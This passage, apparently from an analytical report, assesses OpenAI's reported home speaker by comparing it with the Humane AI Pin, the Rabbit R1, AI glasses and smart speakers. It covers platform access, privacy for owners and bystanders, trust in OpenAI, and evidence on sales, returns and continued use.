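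OpenAI could decide when its own speaker's microphone listens and how the assistant starts a conversation, so an always-ready assistant is easier to build on a speaker than inside an iPhone app. But most of its customers' messages, contacts and payment cards are still on the phone, and a speaker would not lift the phone's restrictions. If Apple does not let ChatGPT read someone's text messages on an iPhone, buying a speaker from OpenAI will not change that.

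### Permission from everybody else

Almost every job reported for OpenAI's speaker depends on other companies' services. *OpenAI’s first hardware product sounds more like a companion than a speaker* (Mirchandani, 2026) describes the speaker as a proactive assistant. For example, if an airline emailed to say that a flight now leaves at six, the speaker could offer to rebook the taxi. It would need access to the mailbox to make the offer, and to the taxi company's service to rebook.

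| Job | What the speaker would need | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling appliances | A link to each appliance, or a shared standard such as Matter | Appliance makers |
| Offering help based on email | Access to the owner's mailbox | Email providers |
| Responding to messages | Access to the owner's messaging accounts | Apple, Meta and other messaging companies |
| Buying things | A shop that admits AI agents, and a way to pay | Shops and payment companies |

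Appliances should be the easiest, because many manufacturers already want their products to work with several assistants. Messages may be the hardest. Apple offers no general way for other companies' software to read and send a customer's iMessages, and it is currently suing OpenAI.

Meta and Amazon are already in a dispute over AI shopping agents. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in September 2026, and Amazon asked Meta to exclude Amazon's shop from the service. Bishop's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (2026) reported that Meta declined and Amazon blocked the agent, citing security, privacy and transparency. Amazon complained that Muse captured customers' login details and did not identify itself as an AI agent. According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon is also working to block agents from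 Google and OpenAI.

Security is a reasonable worry, as Rabbit's keys showed, but Amazon has other motives. TechSpot notes that it earned $68 billion from advertising in the previous year, about a tenth of its revenue. Sponsored listings are unlikely to affect what an agent buys if it goes straight to the cheapest batteries. A shopping speaker from OpenAI would also compete with Amazon's own Alexa speakers.

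The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *爆火了的Muse和Instinct们不能做的，OS3能？* (2026) argues that being able to place an order doesn't mean an agent is allowed to. It quotes Lyu as saying that Rabbit went through this a year and a half earlier. Rabbit was supposed to avoid needing other companies' cooperation by operating websites like a human customer, but those companies can still withdraw their cooperation. Meta responded to Amazon's refusal by announcing a partnership with the grocery service Instacart. Unlike Rabbit in 2024, OpenAI is big enough to make similar deals. Its speaker could then buy groceries from the shops that agreed, but its owner would have to remember which shops they were.

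OS3 instead works through the customer's own computer. A shop may find its activity harder to distinguish from the customer's, but Pogorelec points out that this gives direct control of the computer to software that takes orders from a chat window. The approach would work poorly for a speaker, because the owner would have to leave a laptop running for the speaker to shop.

### If OpenAI makes a phone

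According to MacRumors, the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo, who predicted that OpenAI would make a phone built around an agent, thinks a complete agent service requires control of both the operating system and the hardware. The phone he describes would have two AI processors to handle vision and language at the same time. His reasoning is similar to the argument about phone makers' restrictions, but it supports making a phone and gives little support for making a speaker. On its own phone, OpenAI could let an agent read messages, see the screen and use every app the owner had installed.

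Sam Altman's view on whether AI needs its own device has changed considerably. In spring 2024, according to Nover's *Who needs an AI device?*, he remarked that people probably did not need one, although he was already said to be discussing hardware with Ive. Lyu, who knows Altman, told Engadget in 2025 that he expected OpenAI to choose something like a phone because the audience is much bigger.

If Kuo is right, OpenAI apparently accepts much of the redundancy argument and wants to sell the device that makes the others redundant. The speaker could still be useful alongside a phone. Apple sells HomePods to people with iPhones, and a speaker that shared an agent with its owner's phone could use the phone to show menus and maps and to handle messages. But Kuo's forecast comes from the supply chain, and OpenAI has not announced a phone. Even with one, it would need banks, shops and messaging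 companies to support a new platform, and Amazon could block an agent on an OpenAI phone just as it blocked Muse. Until OpenAI has a phone, the speaker will have to work alongside iPhones and Android phones whose makers are building competing assistants.

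## Cameras, microphones and trust

OpenAI's device would reportedly take in its surroundings without its owner pressing anything, so it raises privacy questions that the AI Pin and the R1 mostly avoided. Owners had to press something to activate those devices, so neither could warn them about a pan boiling over, which requires a device to be monitoring the kitchen already.

### Who can tell when a device is listening

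The AI Pin had no wake word, so its microphone did not have to stay on. According to Humane, a "Trust Light" on the front came on whenever the camera, microphone or other input sensors were active, and a dedicated chip protected the light from interference. Humane designed the pin to stop working after any tampering until the company had serviced it. The light was useful mainly to people facing the wearer who knew what it meant.

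Dezeen's *Rabbit reimagines the digital experience with AI-powered R1 device* reports that Rabbit presented the R1's talk button as a security advantage over smart speakers, which Jesse Lyu called "outdated". The R1's camera pointed into the casing, which blocked the lens until the owner opened the camera. According to Rabbit's instructions, owners do this by double-clicking the button, and they turn the camera with the scroll wheel. A blocked lens is better protection than an indicator light because it cannot photograph the room even if the software malfunctions. A motor turns the lens, so a hacker could in principle turn it too, but anyone looking at the R1 would see it move.

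These safeguards mostly protected owners. A button prevents a device from recording its owner by surprise, but the owner can still use it to record other people.

OpenAI's device would reportedly work very differently. *OpenAI’s First AI Device Could Be a Smart Speaker* (Ticong, 2026) summarises The Information's February report, which said the device would recognise objects, follow nearby conversations and run continuously in the background. The previous autumn, a Financial Times source said the sensors would constantly gather information to build the assistant's "memory", according to Datamation's *OpenAI’s Secret AI Device Faces Pre-Launch Issues* (2025). BGR's *OpenAI's First Device Might Have Been Revealed*, which draws on Bloomberg's later account, says the camera and sensors would help the device understand requests and learn each person's habits. This description could mean constant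 sensing, or sensing only around a conversation.

The lights that reportedly come on while the device listens may not help much. If it listens all day, the lights will either stay on all day, so that people stop noticing them, or come on only during conversations, so that the device looks idle while it is still gathering information. *The Pen* (2026), which presents an assistant worn on the ear, cites studies of wearable cameras in which this kind of uncertainty about recording made both wearers and bystanders less trusting and less comfortable.

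A physical cover would make it clearer when the camera is blocked. Meta's Portal, a video-calling screen for the home, had a switch that slid a shutter over the lens and a red light that showed when the camera and microphone were off. Nobody has reported whether OpenAI's speaker has anything similar. A closed shutter would also prevent the speaker from using its camera for tasks such as looking at a pan.

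### Tracing one suggestion

OpenAI staff reportedly heard that the speaker might suggest going to bed early before a morning meeting. It might do this, for example, if its owner has a 7:30 a.m. meeting and is still on the sofa with a friend at 11 the night before.

| Step | What the speaker would do | Reported | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense | Find the meeting in an email | Access to email | Whether it reads every message |
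| Sense | See and hear that the owner is still up | Camera, sensors, attention to nearby conversations | Whether they run all evening |
| Identify | Recognise the owner's face | Recognition similar to Face ID | What happens to the friend's face |
| Store | Remember when the owner usually goes to bed | A "memory" and learning of habits | What it keeps, where and for how long |
| Infer | Conclude that the owner will be tired | Anticipation of needs | How sure it must be before speaking |
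| Speak | Suggest going to bed | This very example | The wording, and whether it waits for the friend to leave |
| Be overheard | Play the suggestion through a loudspeaker | No private display | Whether it could send a message to a phone instead |

The friend is involved in nearly every step without having agreed to any of them. A phone with Face ID checks the face of whoever holds it up, but a speaker that picks its owner out of a group has to examine the other faces too, even if it discards the results immediately. The friend also learns about the meeting and perhaps about the owner's sleeping habits.

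Computer History, a ChatGPT feature that OpenAI released in summer 2026, offers a clue about how the company might store the speaker's data. It logs what people click and type on a Mac so that ChatGPT can suggest ways to automate their work or finish tasks they have started. Tech Brew's *The AI privacy problem we’re opting into* explains that the log stays on the computer temporarily, but the memories ChatGPT creates from it remain until the user deletes them. If OpenAI treated the speaker's data the same way, the pictures of that evening might soon disappear, while a note that the owner often stays up late, which might well reveal more than the pictures, could last for years.

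The speaker would go considerably further than Computer History, which is off by default and captures no images, video or audio. Altman evidently wants to go further on computers too. Around the same time, he said that a descendant of ChatGPT could have "perfect context of your whole life" within six months, and according to The Free Press Journal he described an assistant that sits in on meetings and calls and remembers what it observes.

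Even with perfect records, the speaker would have to predict when a remark would be welcome. If it checked every five minutes during a 16-hour day, it would decide whether to speak 192 times. Wrongly speaking up in 1% of those cases would produce about two unwelcome remarks a day.

Reicherts and colleagues studied this question by showing people storyboards in which a voice assistant helped with everyday tasks. According to the summary in *Design and Evaluation of Generative Agent-based Platform for Human-Assistant Interaction Research* (2025), participants valued unprompted help that was clearly beneficial and suited the situation, but some disliked the assistant's persistent presence even after technical reassurances. A warning about a boiling pan would probably meet the participants' standard. The bedtime suggestion is more doubtful, and one MacRumors reader wrote in a popular comment,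 "paying $300 for a robot to tell me to go to bed?"

### Trusting OpenAI

In July, Forlini and Herrera argued that buyers might not want an OpenAI device in their homes, however well Ive designs it. They pointed out that OpenAI's board briefly fired Altman in 2023 for not being "consistently candid" and that a long New Yorker article in 2026 questioned his trustworthiness. Gary Sheng, who founded the AI agency Hyperagent Labs, told them that a beautiful device would not make up for a lack of trust.

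Elena Wagenmans, who runs TAYA, said in the same article that people wonder whether an AI device is recording them, and that "it's really uncomfortable to have to ask that question." TAYA sells an AI necklace without an always-on mode, so she benefits when buyers worry about devices that have one. Her observation is still reasonable, though people who meet someone wearing her necklace may also wonder whether it is recording them.

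OpenAI probably has a harder problem with trust than Humane or Rabbit did, partly because few shoppers in 2024 can have had strong opinions about those companies' founders. The amount of information involved is a stronger reason. An R1 sent Rabbit one question or picture at a time, whereas OpenAI could combine what happens in a room with the device owner's emails and ChatGPT conversations. Humane also promised never to sell its customers' data or use it to train its models, while OpenAI has announced no policy for its speaker.

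OpenAI has more money to spend on protecting data than a start-up. Rabbit left secret keys in its code, and according to SafeWise's *Rabbit R1*, the R1 also suffered several data breaches. Good security keeps strangers out, but many people who distrust OpenAI are worried about what the company itself will do.

Altman argues that trust comes with use. "You trust it over time," he said in November 2025, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, and he promised "incredible contextual awareness of your whole life." This is plausible, since an owner could start by letting the speaker read a calendar, find its reminders useful and then give it access to email. The more it learned, the less the owner would have to explain, which is why New Atlas considered context the hardest part of building a home assistant.

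People already tell ChatGPT a great deal. Tech Brew cites a Washington Post analysis of almost 50,000 conversations, in some of which users disclosed medical and mental health information, family disputes and more than 550 different email addresses. Some people clearly accept sharing this information, or do not think about it. But they chose what to type, whereas a speaker that follows conversations would also pick up things nobody meant to tell it.

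Altman's argument works better for reliability than for confidentiality. After a month, owners will know whether the speaker's suggestions are any good, but they can't learn from using it who has listened to their recordings. Ticong notes that Amazon and Google faced scrutiny after reports that human reviewers had listened to snippets from their assistants. Companies can also change the terms after people have bought a device. Amazon later withdrew the option that let Echo owners keep their voice recordings out of its cloud, according to WashU, a university in St Louis. Independent audits, or processing recordings entirely on the speaker, would therefore give owners better reason to trust that their recordings are confidential than years of pleasant use would.

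A TechRadar columnist rejected Altman's claim that such a device could be calming, and called it "surveillance, voluntary, but all-encompassing." It would be voluntary for the owner, but guests, children and flatmates would have much less choice.

### The other people in the room

The best recent evidence about bystanders comes from research on camera glasses. *Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 525 people in China, made up of 232 current or potential wearers and 293 people the glasses might record. The survey described six situations in public, semi-public, and private or sensitive places, with either strangers or acquaintances. Bystanders said what information and protection they would expect, and wearers said what they would be willing to provide.

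Bystanders wanted more say before recording began, and more control over the sharing of their data, than wearers were willing to give. In sensitive situations, between 65% and 90% of bystanders said they would act to defend themselves. People often say they would object and then keep quiet, so the share who would act is probably lower. The difference between bystanders' and wearers' answers is more informative, since both groups were asked about the same situations.

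The researchers then interviewed 20 people, in pairs of one specialist and one experienced user, about twelve ways to protect bystanders. None solved the problem without creating another. For example, a signal that bystanders are sure to notice interrupts everybody, and a system that lets them refuse to be recorded leaves the effort to them. OpenAI would face the same choice. If its speaker announced its camera to every visitor, they would know about it, but the announcements would be very tiresome.

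A speaker is easier to deal with than glasses in some ways, because it stays where its owner puts it and visitors can ask about it once. But every day it records the people who live with it, including children.

Removing the wake word may not reassure people, and a button may not either. In focus groups reported in *Convenience vs. Control* (2026), young people worried that voice assistants were always listening for their wake words, and one suspected that Siri might be listening even when "you don't click the mic icon". These discussions show that some people doubt even a control they can see, though focus groups cannot measure how common such suspicions are.

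A device could also record only while its owner is speaking, like a system described in *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a review of research. People preferred that system to continuous recording on some measures of privacy and social fear, though they were judging demonstrations. It can still record a bystander who talks at the same time as the wearer. A speaker built this way could use what its owner had just said but could offer little help while the owner was silent.

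Bystanders' discomfort evidently does not stop people from buying a wearable camera, perhaps because bystanders are not the ones paying. Wang and colleagues write that the recording light on an early model of Meta's Ray-Ban glasses was hard to see in bright surroundings and meant nothing to people who did not know the product. Yet the Ray-Ban Meta glasses have sold more than 2 million units. Bystanders may have more influence at home, where a partner who dislikes the speaker can insist on returning it.

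### Privacy in 2024

Some people were wary of the AI Pin from the start. In November 2023, PC Gamer's *Humane debuts a $699 AI pin* said in its headline that the writer would be "far too nervous" to wear one in public. Humane's Imran Chaudhri had tried to prevent that reaction by saying that the pin "doesn't do anything until you engage with it."

When Wong wore a white AI Pin around New York, people stared at it on the street, on the subway and in shops, and he wondered whether they feared he was recording them. But nobody objected, even when they heard him say "Take a photo". The only person who spoke to him about the pin was a pizzeria cashier who had seen it on TikTok and wanted to know if it worked. Wong remembered much more hostility towards Google Glass, the camera headset he had worn in 2013.

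The reviews TechRadar collected were mostly about features that did not work reliably. The R1's exposed keys became known after reviewers had already panned it, so the exposure cannot explain its bad start. Reviews don't include the views of people who saw a camera on a stranger's shirt and decided never to buy such a device. Even so, privacy was at most a minor reason that the AI Pin and the R1 failed.

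The AI Pin and the R1 wait for the user to press a button, so they cannot offer unprompted help. Their sales therefore don't show whether people will accept constant sensing in return for such help. One of the main risks for OpenAI's speaker is that people won't, and anyone who judges it only by these two devices will overlook that risk.

### A device that seems alive

Another worry is that the moving parts may make the device seem alive, and people may treat it as a friend. OpenAI's developers have apparently thought about this. Datamation reported that one of the Financial Times' sources described the aim as "a friend who's a computer who isn't your weird AI girlfriend", and that another said the assistant should be neither too flattering nor too blunt.

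Companionship can be a good reason to buy a device. ElliQ, a companion for older people, also tracks appointments and wellness information such as heart rate and blood pressure, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Someone who lives alone may welcome both the reminders and the jokes. OpenAI's intended customers may have less need for company, since The Next Web says OpenAI wants to make busy people more productive.

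Altman drew criticism in August 2026 when he suggested a similar idea, that ChatGPT could make a daily podcast about a user's children. *Sam Altman says a ‘cool use case’ for ChatGPT is a daily* (Van Leuven, 2026) described the replies as brutal, and one person called replacing human connection with AI "the worst possible use case". People who reply to Altman online are not a representative sample, but some of them might otherwise be likely customers.

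The conversations that the Washington Post analysed show that people will confide in a plain text box, though many of those users may have wanted only advice and felt no attachment to it. A device that moves, remembers and starts conversations gives people more reasons to grow fond of it. They might then tell it more and find it harder to switch off when a visitor asks. OpenAI could reduce both risks by letting owners turn off the movement and unprompted remarks while keeping the music and timers.

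## Sales, returns and continued use

People can buy a gadget they object to in principle, or admire one they don't use, so their behavior with the AI Pin and the R1 is worth measuring separately from their opinions. Orders measure curiosity, because many buyers pay before they have tried the product or read a review. Returns measure how many buyers were dissatisfied enough to ask for their money back. Retention, the share of buyers who still use a product after a given time, measures habit.

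Most of the figures for Humane come from The Verge's August 2024 article *Humane’s daily returns are outpacing sales*, whose reporter obtained internal data. A Humane spokesperson said the article contained inaccuracies, "including the financial data", but would not identify any. The R1's figures come from Rabbit and its founder, Jesse Lyu, who had an incentive to present them favourably.

| | AI Pin | R1 |
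|---|---|---|
| What the company hoped for | About 100,000 in the first year | 500 on launch day |
| Orders | About 10,000 pins and accessories shipped by August 2024 | 10,000 on launch day, 130,000 by June 2024 |
| Returns | More than $1 million, against $9 million in sales | Unknown |
| Continued use | Unknown | About 5,000 people at the same time, in autumn 2024 |

### Orders

Rabbit sold twenty times as many R1s on the first day as it had hoped. It sold three batches of 10,000 within four days of announcing the R1, according to The Decoder's *Rabbit's R1 AI first hardware sold out the first three batches* (2024). No customer had received an R1 by then, so buyers had only Lyu's stage presentation to go on. In June, Rabbit said it had sold 130,000, according to tech360.tv's *Rabbit Sells 130,000 R1 Units, Claims Early Bugs are Mostly Fixed* (2024). At $199 each, that would have brought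 in about $26 million.

Humane announced the AI Pin five months before it shipped, so it also had time to collect orders before the reviews came out. By August 2024, four months after the first deliveries, lifetime sales had just passed $9 million. On these figures, the R1 outsold the AI Pin by at least thirteen to one.

Price probably explains much of the difference, since a merely curious buyer will risk $199 more readily than $699 and a monthly bill. But the products also differed, as Rabbit promised software that would order taxis and meals, and its customers didn't have to wear anything. OpenAI therefore can't use the comparison to estimate how many buyers it would lose by charging $400 instead of $200. The sales do suggest that more than 100,000 people were willing to buy cheap AI hardware from a company few of them can have known.

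### The cost over two years

The AI Pin cost more to buy than the R1 and also needed a subscription, which the R1 did not. Humane lowered the AI Pin's price to $499 in October 2024 to attract more buyers, but that version came without the original accessories (Fortune, 2025).

| Device | Purchase price | 24 months' subscription | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Pin at launch | $699 | $576 | $1,275 |
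| AI Pin from October 2024 | $499 | $576 | $1,075 |
| R1 | $199 | None | $199 |
| OpenAI's device without a subscription | $300 to $400 | None | $300 to $400 |
| OpenAI's device at Humane's monthly fee | $300 to $400 | $576 | $876 to $976 |

The last row is only an illustration, because OpenAI has not announced a price or a subscription. The R1's total excludes mobile data, which owners could avoid by using Wi-Fi, and the optional fees Rabbit later charged for its app-writing agent.

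In *OpenAI's ring-shaped smart speaker will reportedly cost between $300 and $400*, Washenko (2026) called the reported price "ambitiously high". It is high for a speaker, but OpenAI could sell its device for $400, charge $36 a month and still cost customers slightly less over two years than the AI Pin did. This comparison favors OpenAI because Humane's fee included a phone number and mobile data, which a home speaker doesn't need. Even without a subscription, OpenAI's device would cost at least 50% more than the R1.

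### Returns

Between May and August 2024, customers returned more AI Pins than they bought. This compares returns of pins bought at launch with new orders placed months later, so it is mainly evidence that new orders had nearly stopped. Returns could have exceeded sales even if most buyers kept their pins. For example, if 8,000 people received a pin in the spring and 15% of them returned it over the summer, there would be more returns than sales if Humane sold fewer than 1,200 new pins in those months.

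The share of buyers who returned their pins is harder to determine. The Verge reported that customers still had about 8,000 pins in June and closer to 7,000 in August. Engadget's *People are returning Humane AI Pins faster than the company can sell* reported 3,000 returns out of 10,000 sold, apparently by subtracting the 7,000 from the number shipped. But the 10,000 included accessories, so this method overstates returns. The $1 million value of the returned goods suggests a lower number. At $699 each, that equals about 1,400 pins. Adding these to the 7,000 pins that customers still had gives about 8,400 received, for a return rate of 17%. The true rate was probably between 17% and 30%.

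Either rate would have been very expensive for Humane, because it could not resell returned pins. Each pin was tied to its first owner through T-Mobile's network, and Humane could not reassign it. One source said the company was keeping the returned pins in the hope of solving the problem.

Before the launch, Humane gave pins to a small group of testers that included employees, investors, and the founders' parents and friends. Many of them raised concerns, even though such testers would normally be inclined to be kind. One told customer support that the pin was "disorienting" and "frustrating". OpenAI's own staff and investors will presumably try its speaker before anyone else does, and their complaints would be much more informative than their praise.

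No equivalent return rate exists for the R1. Even if one did, it would be hard to compare with Humane's, because disappointed owners have less reason to return the $199 R1 than the $699 AI Pin. The R1 could have few returns and still have many unhappy owners.

### Ten days' notice

On 18 February 2025, HP (2025) announced that it would pay $116 million for much of Humane. It acquired Humane's Cosmos software platform, more than 300 patents and patent applications, and a group of engineers and designers who would form a new laboratory, HP IQ, to work on AI for HP's computers, printers and conference rooms. It did not buy the AI Pin business (Nolan, 2025).

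HP paid about half of what investors had put into Humane, and a small fraction of the company's 2023 valuation of $850 million, according to TechSpot. Altman was one of those investors, so he had a financial reason to study what went wrong. HP evidently wanted Humane's staff and software. Its decision not to buy the pin is weak evidence that owners disliked it, because a company of HP's size would have had little use for a product with about 7,000 owners even if they had all loved it.

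Humane gave AI Pin owners ten days' notice before the pins stopped making calls, sending messages and answering questions at noon Pacific time on 28 February. Humane said that offline functions would remain, but the only example in the customer advice that Willison (2025) quoted was "battery level, etc." Owners had to download their photographs and notes before the shutdown because Humane planned to erase all remaining customer data when it turned off the servers.

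Only customers still within the 90-day return period could get a refund for their pin. TechSpot (2025) reported that this covered pins shipped on or after 15 November 2024, and that subscribers would be refunded for the unused part of their last month. Nobody got two years of service from an AI Pin, so its two-year cost is theoretical. At list prices, someone who received a pin in mid-April 2024 paid about $950 for ten and a half months, or $90 a month. Someone whose $499 pin shipped on 14 November, one day too early for a refund, paid about $580 for three and a half months.

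Like the R1, OpenAI's speaker would depend on its maker's servers. OpenAI is in far less danger of running out of money than Humane was, but large companies also abandon products that sell badly. A buyer who remembers the AI Pin may reasonably want a promise that the speaker will keep working for several years, or at least that it will still play music if OpenAI stops supporting it. If OpenAI expects the speaker to succeed, it can expect such a promise to cost little.

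### Who was still using the R1

In September 2024 The Verge reported that only about 5,000 of the R1's 100,000 buyers used it each day. The number came from Lyu's interview with the business magazine Fast Company. If the figure had been right, 95% of buyers would not have used their R1s on a typical day, less than six months after the first deliveries.

On 7 October The Verge added a correction. Fast Company had misquoted Lyu, who said he had been talking about concurrent users, meaning people using the product at the same time. This changes what the figure means, because a service with 5,000 users at any moment may have many more over a whole day.

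A figure of 5,000 people using the R1 at every moment of the day may be too high. It would mean 120,000 hours of use a day. At ten minutes a day each, that would require 720,000 users, several times the number of R1s in existence. If all 100,000 buyers still used the device, they would have to average 72 minutes a day, which is hard to believe when some reviewers drained the battery in three hours.

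Lyu may have meant the busiest moment of the day, which would lower the total. He may also have been counting every R1 connected to Rabbit's servers, whether or not anyone was talking to it. If owners left their R1s on for an average of eight hours a day, 5,000 connections would correspond to 15,000 daily owners, or 15% of buyers. If they left them on around the clock, the total would be 5,000, the number in the original story. Because the corrected figure is compatible with very different levels of use, it is not a reliable measure of the R1's retention rate.

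Rabbit's other claim about use is also weak evidence that people kept using the R1. When the company announced 130,000 sales in June 2024, Lyu said that usage was doubling every two weeks. But Rabbit was still delivering R1s ordered in January, in batches scheduled from May to July, and total usage would rise quickly if thousands of people were receiving their devices each week. The doubling can't have lasted long, because usage would have grown 128-fold by late September.

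A simple, useful retention figure for the R1 would be the share of people who received one at least six months ago and asked it for something in the past week. For the AI Pin, the number of owners still paying $24 a month would have been a good substitute, since the pin was of little use without the subscription.

Even a reliable figure for continued use of the R1 would be hard to interpret if it were low, because owners might have stopped using it either because they didn't need a second device or because the R1 kept making mistakes. High retention would be far more informative, since people who keep using a flawed product must want what it does. The R1's poor reputation in 2026 makes high retention unlikely, but low retention would be weak evidence about demand for a similar device that worked well.

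Forrester's *rabbit's r1 Personal AI Device (PAD)* gave a reason to expect low retention even from a good product. The R1 was one more thing to buy, charge, configure and carry, and Forrester expected the novelty of a stand-alone device to wear off quickly. It considered this one of the main reasons people don't use wearables. As a speaker that sits on a kitchen counter, OpenAI's device would avoid part of the problem because it wouldn't have to be carried and could stay near its charger. Its owner would still have to configure it and connect it to other accounts if it is to manage email and appliances.

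### Glasses, recorders and pendants

The market has changed since 2024, and some AI hardware now sells well. In May, The Gadgeteer's *Best AI Wearables* (2026) said the category had been "a punchline" for about a year but no longer was. Its evidence includes a magazine award and two acquisitions, which don't show how many people bought the products. Sales of AI glasses support the claim better.

In January 2026, Cristiano Amon of Qualcomm put shipments of AI glasses from all manufacturers at about 10 million a year. He also told Axios that he expected glasses to outsell every other kind of AI device, including jewellery and earbuds with cameras. Meta, whose Ray-Ban model costs $379, is the best-known seller. Eadicicco, a journalist who tried wearing several AI gadgets at work, wrote that Meta is selling millions of pairs and that Samsung plans to launch its own glasses this year.

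Even one year of such sales far exceeds the 130,000 R1s and shows that some people will buy AI hardware. But it doesn't measure demand for an AI assistant, because someone who pays $379 for Ray-Bans also gets a camera, headphones and sunglasses from a fashionable brand, and could be happy with them without ever asking the assistant a question. Sales of OpenAI's speaker will be just as hard to interpret if many owners mostly play music on it.

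AI recorders have a narrower purpose than the AI Pin or the R1 had. They listen to a meeting or conversation and turn it into notes. Sacra's *AI Pendant Form Factor Absorbed* reports that Plaud, one of the best-known makers, has kept growing, though this is a market-research site's brief summary, not an audited account. Amazon bought the start-up Bee in July 2025 and has since expanded its range. CBS News' *Amazon launches new "personal AI" devices that can listen to your conversations* (2026) described two new products in October, a silicone wristband that can also clip to clothing and a recorder that attaches magnetically to the back of a phone, and so is meant to be used with the phone rather than replace it.

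Sales of AI recorders suggest that people will pay for a separate AI device when it handles one task they already have. This is only modestly encouraging for OpenAI, because its speaker reportedly has many uses and no obvious main one.

Pendants have done worst, although Meta did buy one maker, Limitless, in December 2025. It stopped selling the Limitless pendant to new customers. Friend, a start-up that sells a pendant as a companion, spent more than a million dollars on advertisements in the New York subway. Sacra's *Built-In AI Beats Dedicated Pendant* puts Friend's sales at only $348,000 by September 2025, about a third of what it spent on the campaign if both figures are right. Sacra also says that Friend moved towards a web chatbot in October.

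Sacra slightly overstates the case when it concludes that the market for pendants "has already been absorbed or unwound" and that people will get always-on AI through earbuds, glasses, watches and phones. Friend returned to hardware with a new talking pendant after Bloomberg's July 2026 report on the speaker. PYMNTS's *Friend’s Talking Pendant Gives OpenAI’s Screenless Future a Voice* suggested that the pendant might be the first real preview of the kind of companion OpenAI is building. Acquisitions are not always failures either. Amazon kept Bee's products going and added to them, whereas HP and Meta wanted the people and technology more than the gadgets.

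It is too early to judge the newest AI gadgets by returns or continued use. When CBS News surveyed AI gadgets in September 2026, Meta had only just announced a device that CBS compared to a Tamagotchi, a 1990s virtual pet. Return and retention figures for these gadgets will take months to appear, and their makers may never publish them.

### Asking people whether they would buy one

A survey asking people today whether they would buy a talking speaker from OpenAI would almost certainly overstate sales, a problem economists call hypothetical bias. People can say yes without spending the $300 or more that the speaker would cost. They also imagine the device working as the question describes it. Someone asked in 2023 about a pin that answers questions and translates conversations would have pictured instant, correct answers, but the actual pin ran warm and could take ten seconds to report an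 error.

People who sincerely intend to buy a product "in the next year" may lose interest, see a bad review or get something similar free on their phones. Others say yes to be agreeable, or because they like the idea of being someone who owns new technology.

Many people who ordered Humane's AI Pin cancelled or returned it, even though placing an order is a much stronger commitment than ticking a box in a survey. Customers cancelled about 1,000 orders before they shipped. If Humane shipped about 10,000 items and 17% to 30% of them came back, then out of every 100 orders, about nine were cancelled, 15 to 27 were returned and 64 to 76 were kept. Some of the buyers who kept their pins must have stopped using them.

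Surveys can also underestimate demand, because people are bad at predicting whether they will want something they have never used. Surveys work better for comparisons. If twice as many people said they would buy the speaker at $200 as at $400, the difference would help OpenAI set the price, even though both estimates of demand were too high.

### A hundred million devices

OpenAI's ambitions are much larger than anything in this record. In *OpenAI Is Building a New Device. Here's What We Know So Far*, Urwin describes a leaked conversation in which Altman told staff that OpenAI would reach 100 million devices faster than any other company had with a new product. Altman also thought that buying io could add $1 trillion to OpenAI's value. The 100 million presumably covers the whole family of devices, not only the speaker.

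At the rate Amon gave in January, all the makers of AI glasses together would still need ten years to ship 100 million devices. That number is about 770 times the number of R1s that Rabbit said it had sold. The makers of smart speakers and displays shipped more than 100 million devices in 2022, but they did so as a group, with cheap models and after years of building the market.

OpenAI has a great advantage over Humane and Rabbit because so many people already use ChatGPT. More than 150 million people a week were using its voice and dictation features when GPT-Live came out, and many more only type. If 1% of the voice users bought a speaker, OpenAI would sell 1.5 million, more than eleven times Rabbit's total. At $350 each, they would bring in $525 million. To sell 100 million to the same group, two out of every three would have to buy one, although all of them can already talk to ChatGPT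 on a device they own.

The speaker could therefore outsell the AI Pin and the R1 by a wide margin and still fall far short of what Altman told his staff. It might even lose money. OpenAI paid about $6.5 billion for io, and at $350 each it would have to sell nearly 19 million speakers to take in that amount, before paying for parts or for a hardware team that Forlini and Herrera put at more than 400 people.

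OpenAI may not need the speaker to pay for itself. Forlini and Herrera argue that hardware is a way to keep customers now that OpenAI is no longer the undisputed leader in language models. Someone with a ChatGPT speaker in the kitchen has a reason to stay with ChatGPT even if a rival's model is slightly better. On that reasoning, OpenAI could accept a thin profit on each speaker, but only if owners kept using it after the first few weeks, because an unused speaker would give them no reason to stay.

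## What smart speakers show about talking devices at home

The AI Pin and the R1 suggest that OpenAI's device will attract a burst of curious orders, then bad reviews and returns. Smart speakers suggest a different outcome that would also disappoint OpenAI. Tens of millions of people bought one and kept talking to it, but mostly to play music and set timers, and Amazon lost billions of dollars on its devices.

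### A pin, a handheld and a speaker

A good reference class contains products that had the same difficulties as the new one, and those difficulties depend heavily on where people use the device.

| | Worn pin | Handheld | Home speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Small battery that has to last a day out | Small battery, charged daily | A charger or socket nearby |
| Noise | Streets, shops, trains | The same when out, less at home | Television, cooking, other conversations |
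| Strangers | Overhear most requests | Overhear requests made in public | Rarely present |
| The owner's phone | In a pocket | In a pocket or the other hand | Often in another room |
| What it has to replace | The phone, while its owner is out | Apps on the phone | A trip to fetch the phone, or a cheaper speaker |

The last row matters most. Humane's and Rabbit's devices had to be more useful than a phone that was already within reach, whereas a kitchen speaker is useful if it saves its owner from fetching a phone from the hall. That is much easier to achieve, but people will pay less for that convenience.

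Some smart speakers failed too. Harman Kardon's Invoke, a 2017 speaker built for Microsoft's assistant Cortana, lost Cortana within four years, and Meta stopped selling its Portal screens to households in 2022. Amazon and Google sold a large share of smart speakers, and both offered cheap models. A newcomer with an expensive model may not share their success.

OpenAI might reject the comparison with smart speakers. MacRumors reports that OpenAI does not regard Apple's HomePod as comparable, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Redefine Smart Speakers With First AI Device* (2026) quotes a court filing in which OpenAI said it was making "something entirely new and different from anything at Apple." The filing asked a judge to dismiss Apple's trade-secrets lawsuit, so OpenAI had a strong reason to stress the differences. An Echo already does some of what OpenAI plans, including playing media, controlling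 appliances and answering questions. The planned device's camera, moving parts and unprompted help are less familiar, and ElliQ and a failed robot called Jibo are better precedents for those features.

### Who owns one, and what they ask for

A 2022 survey by the broadcaster NPR and Edison Research found that 35% of Americans owned a smart speaker, according to *Challenges and Opportunities for the Design of Smart Speakers* (2023). Alexa now runs on more than 600 million devices worldwide, according to *Amazon's Next-Gen Voice Assistant*. That number includes televisions and other products as well as speakers, but it is far more than the 130,000 R1s Rabbit sold.

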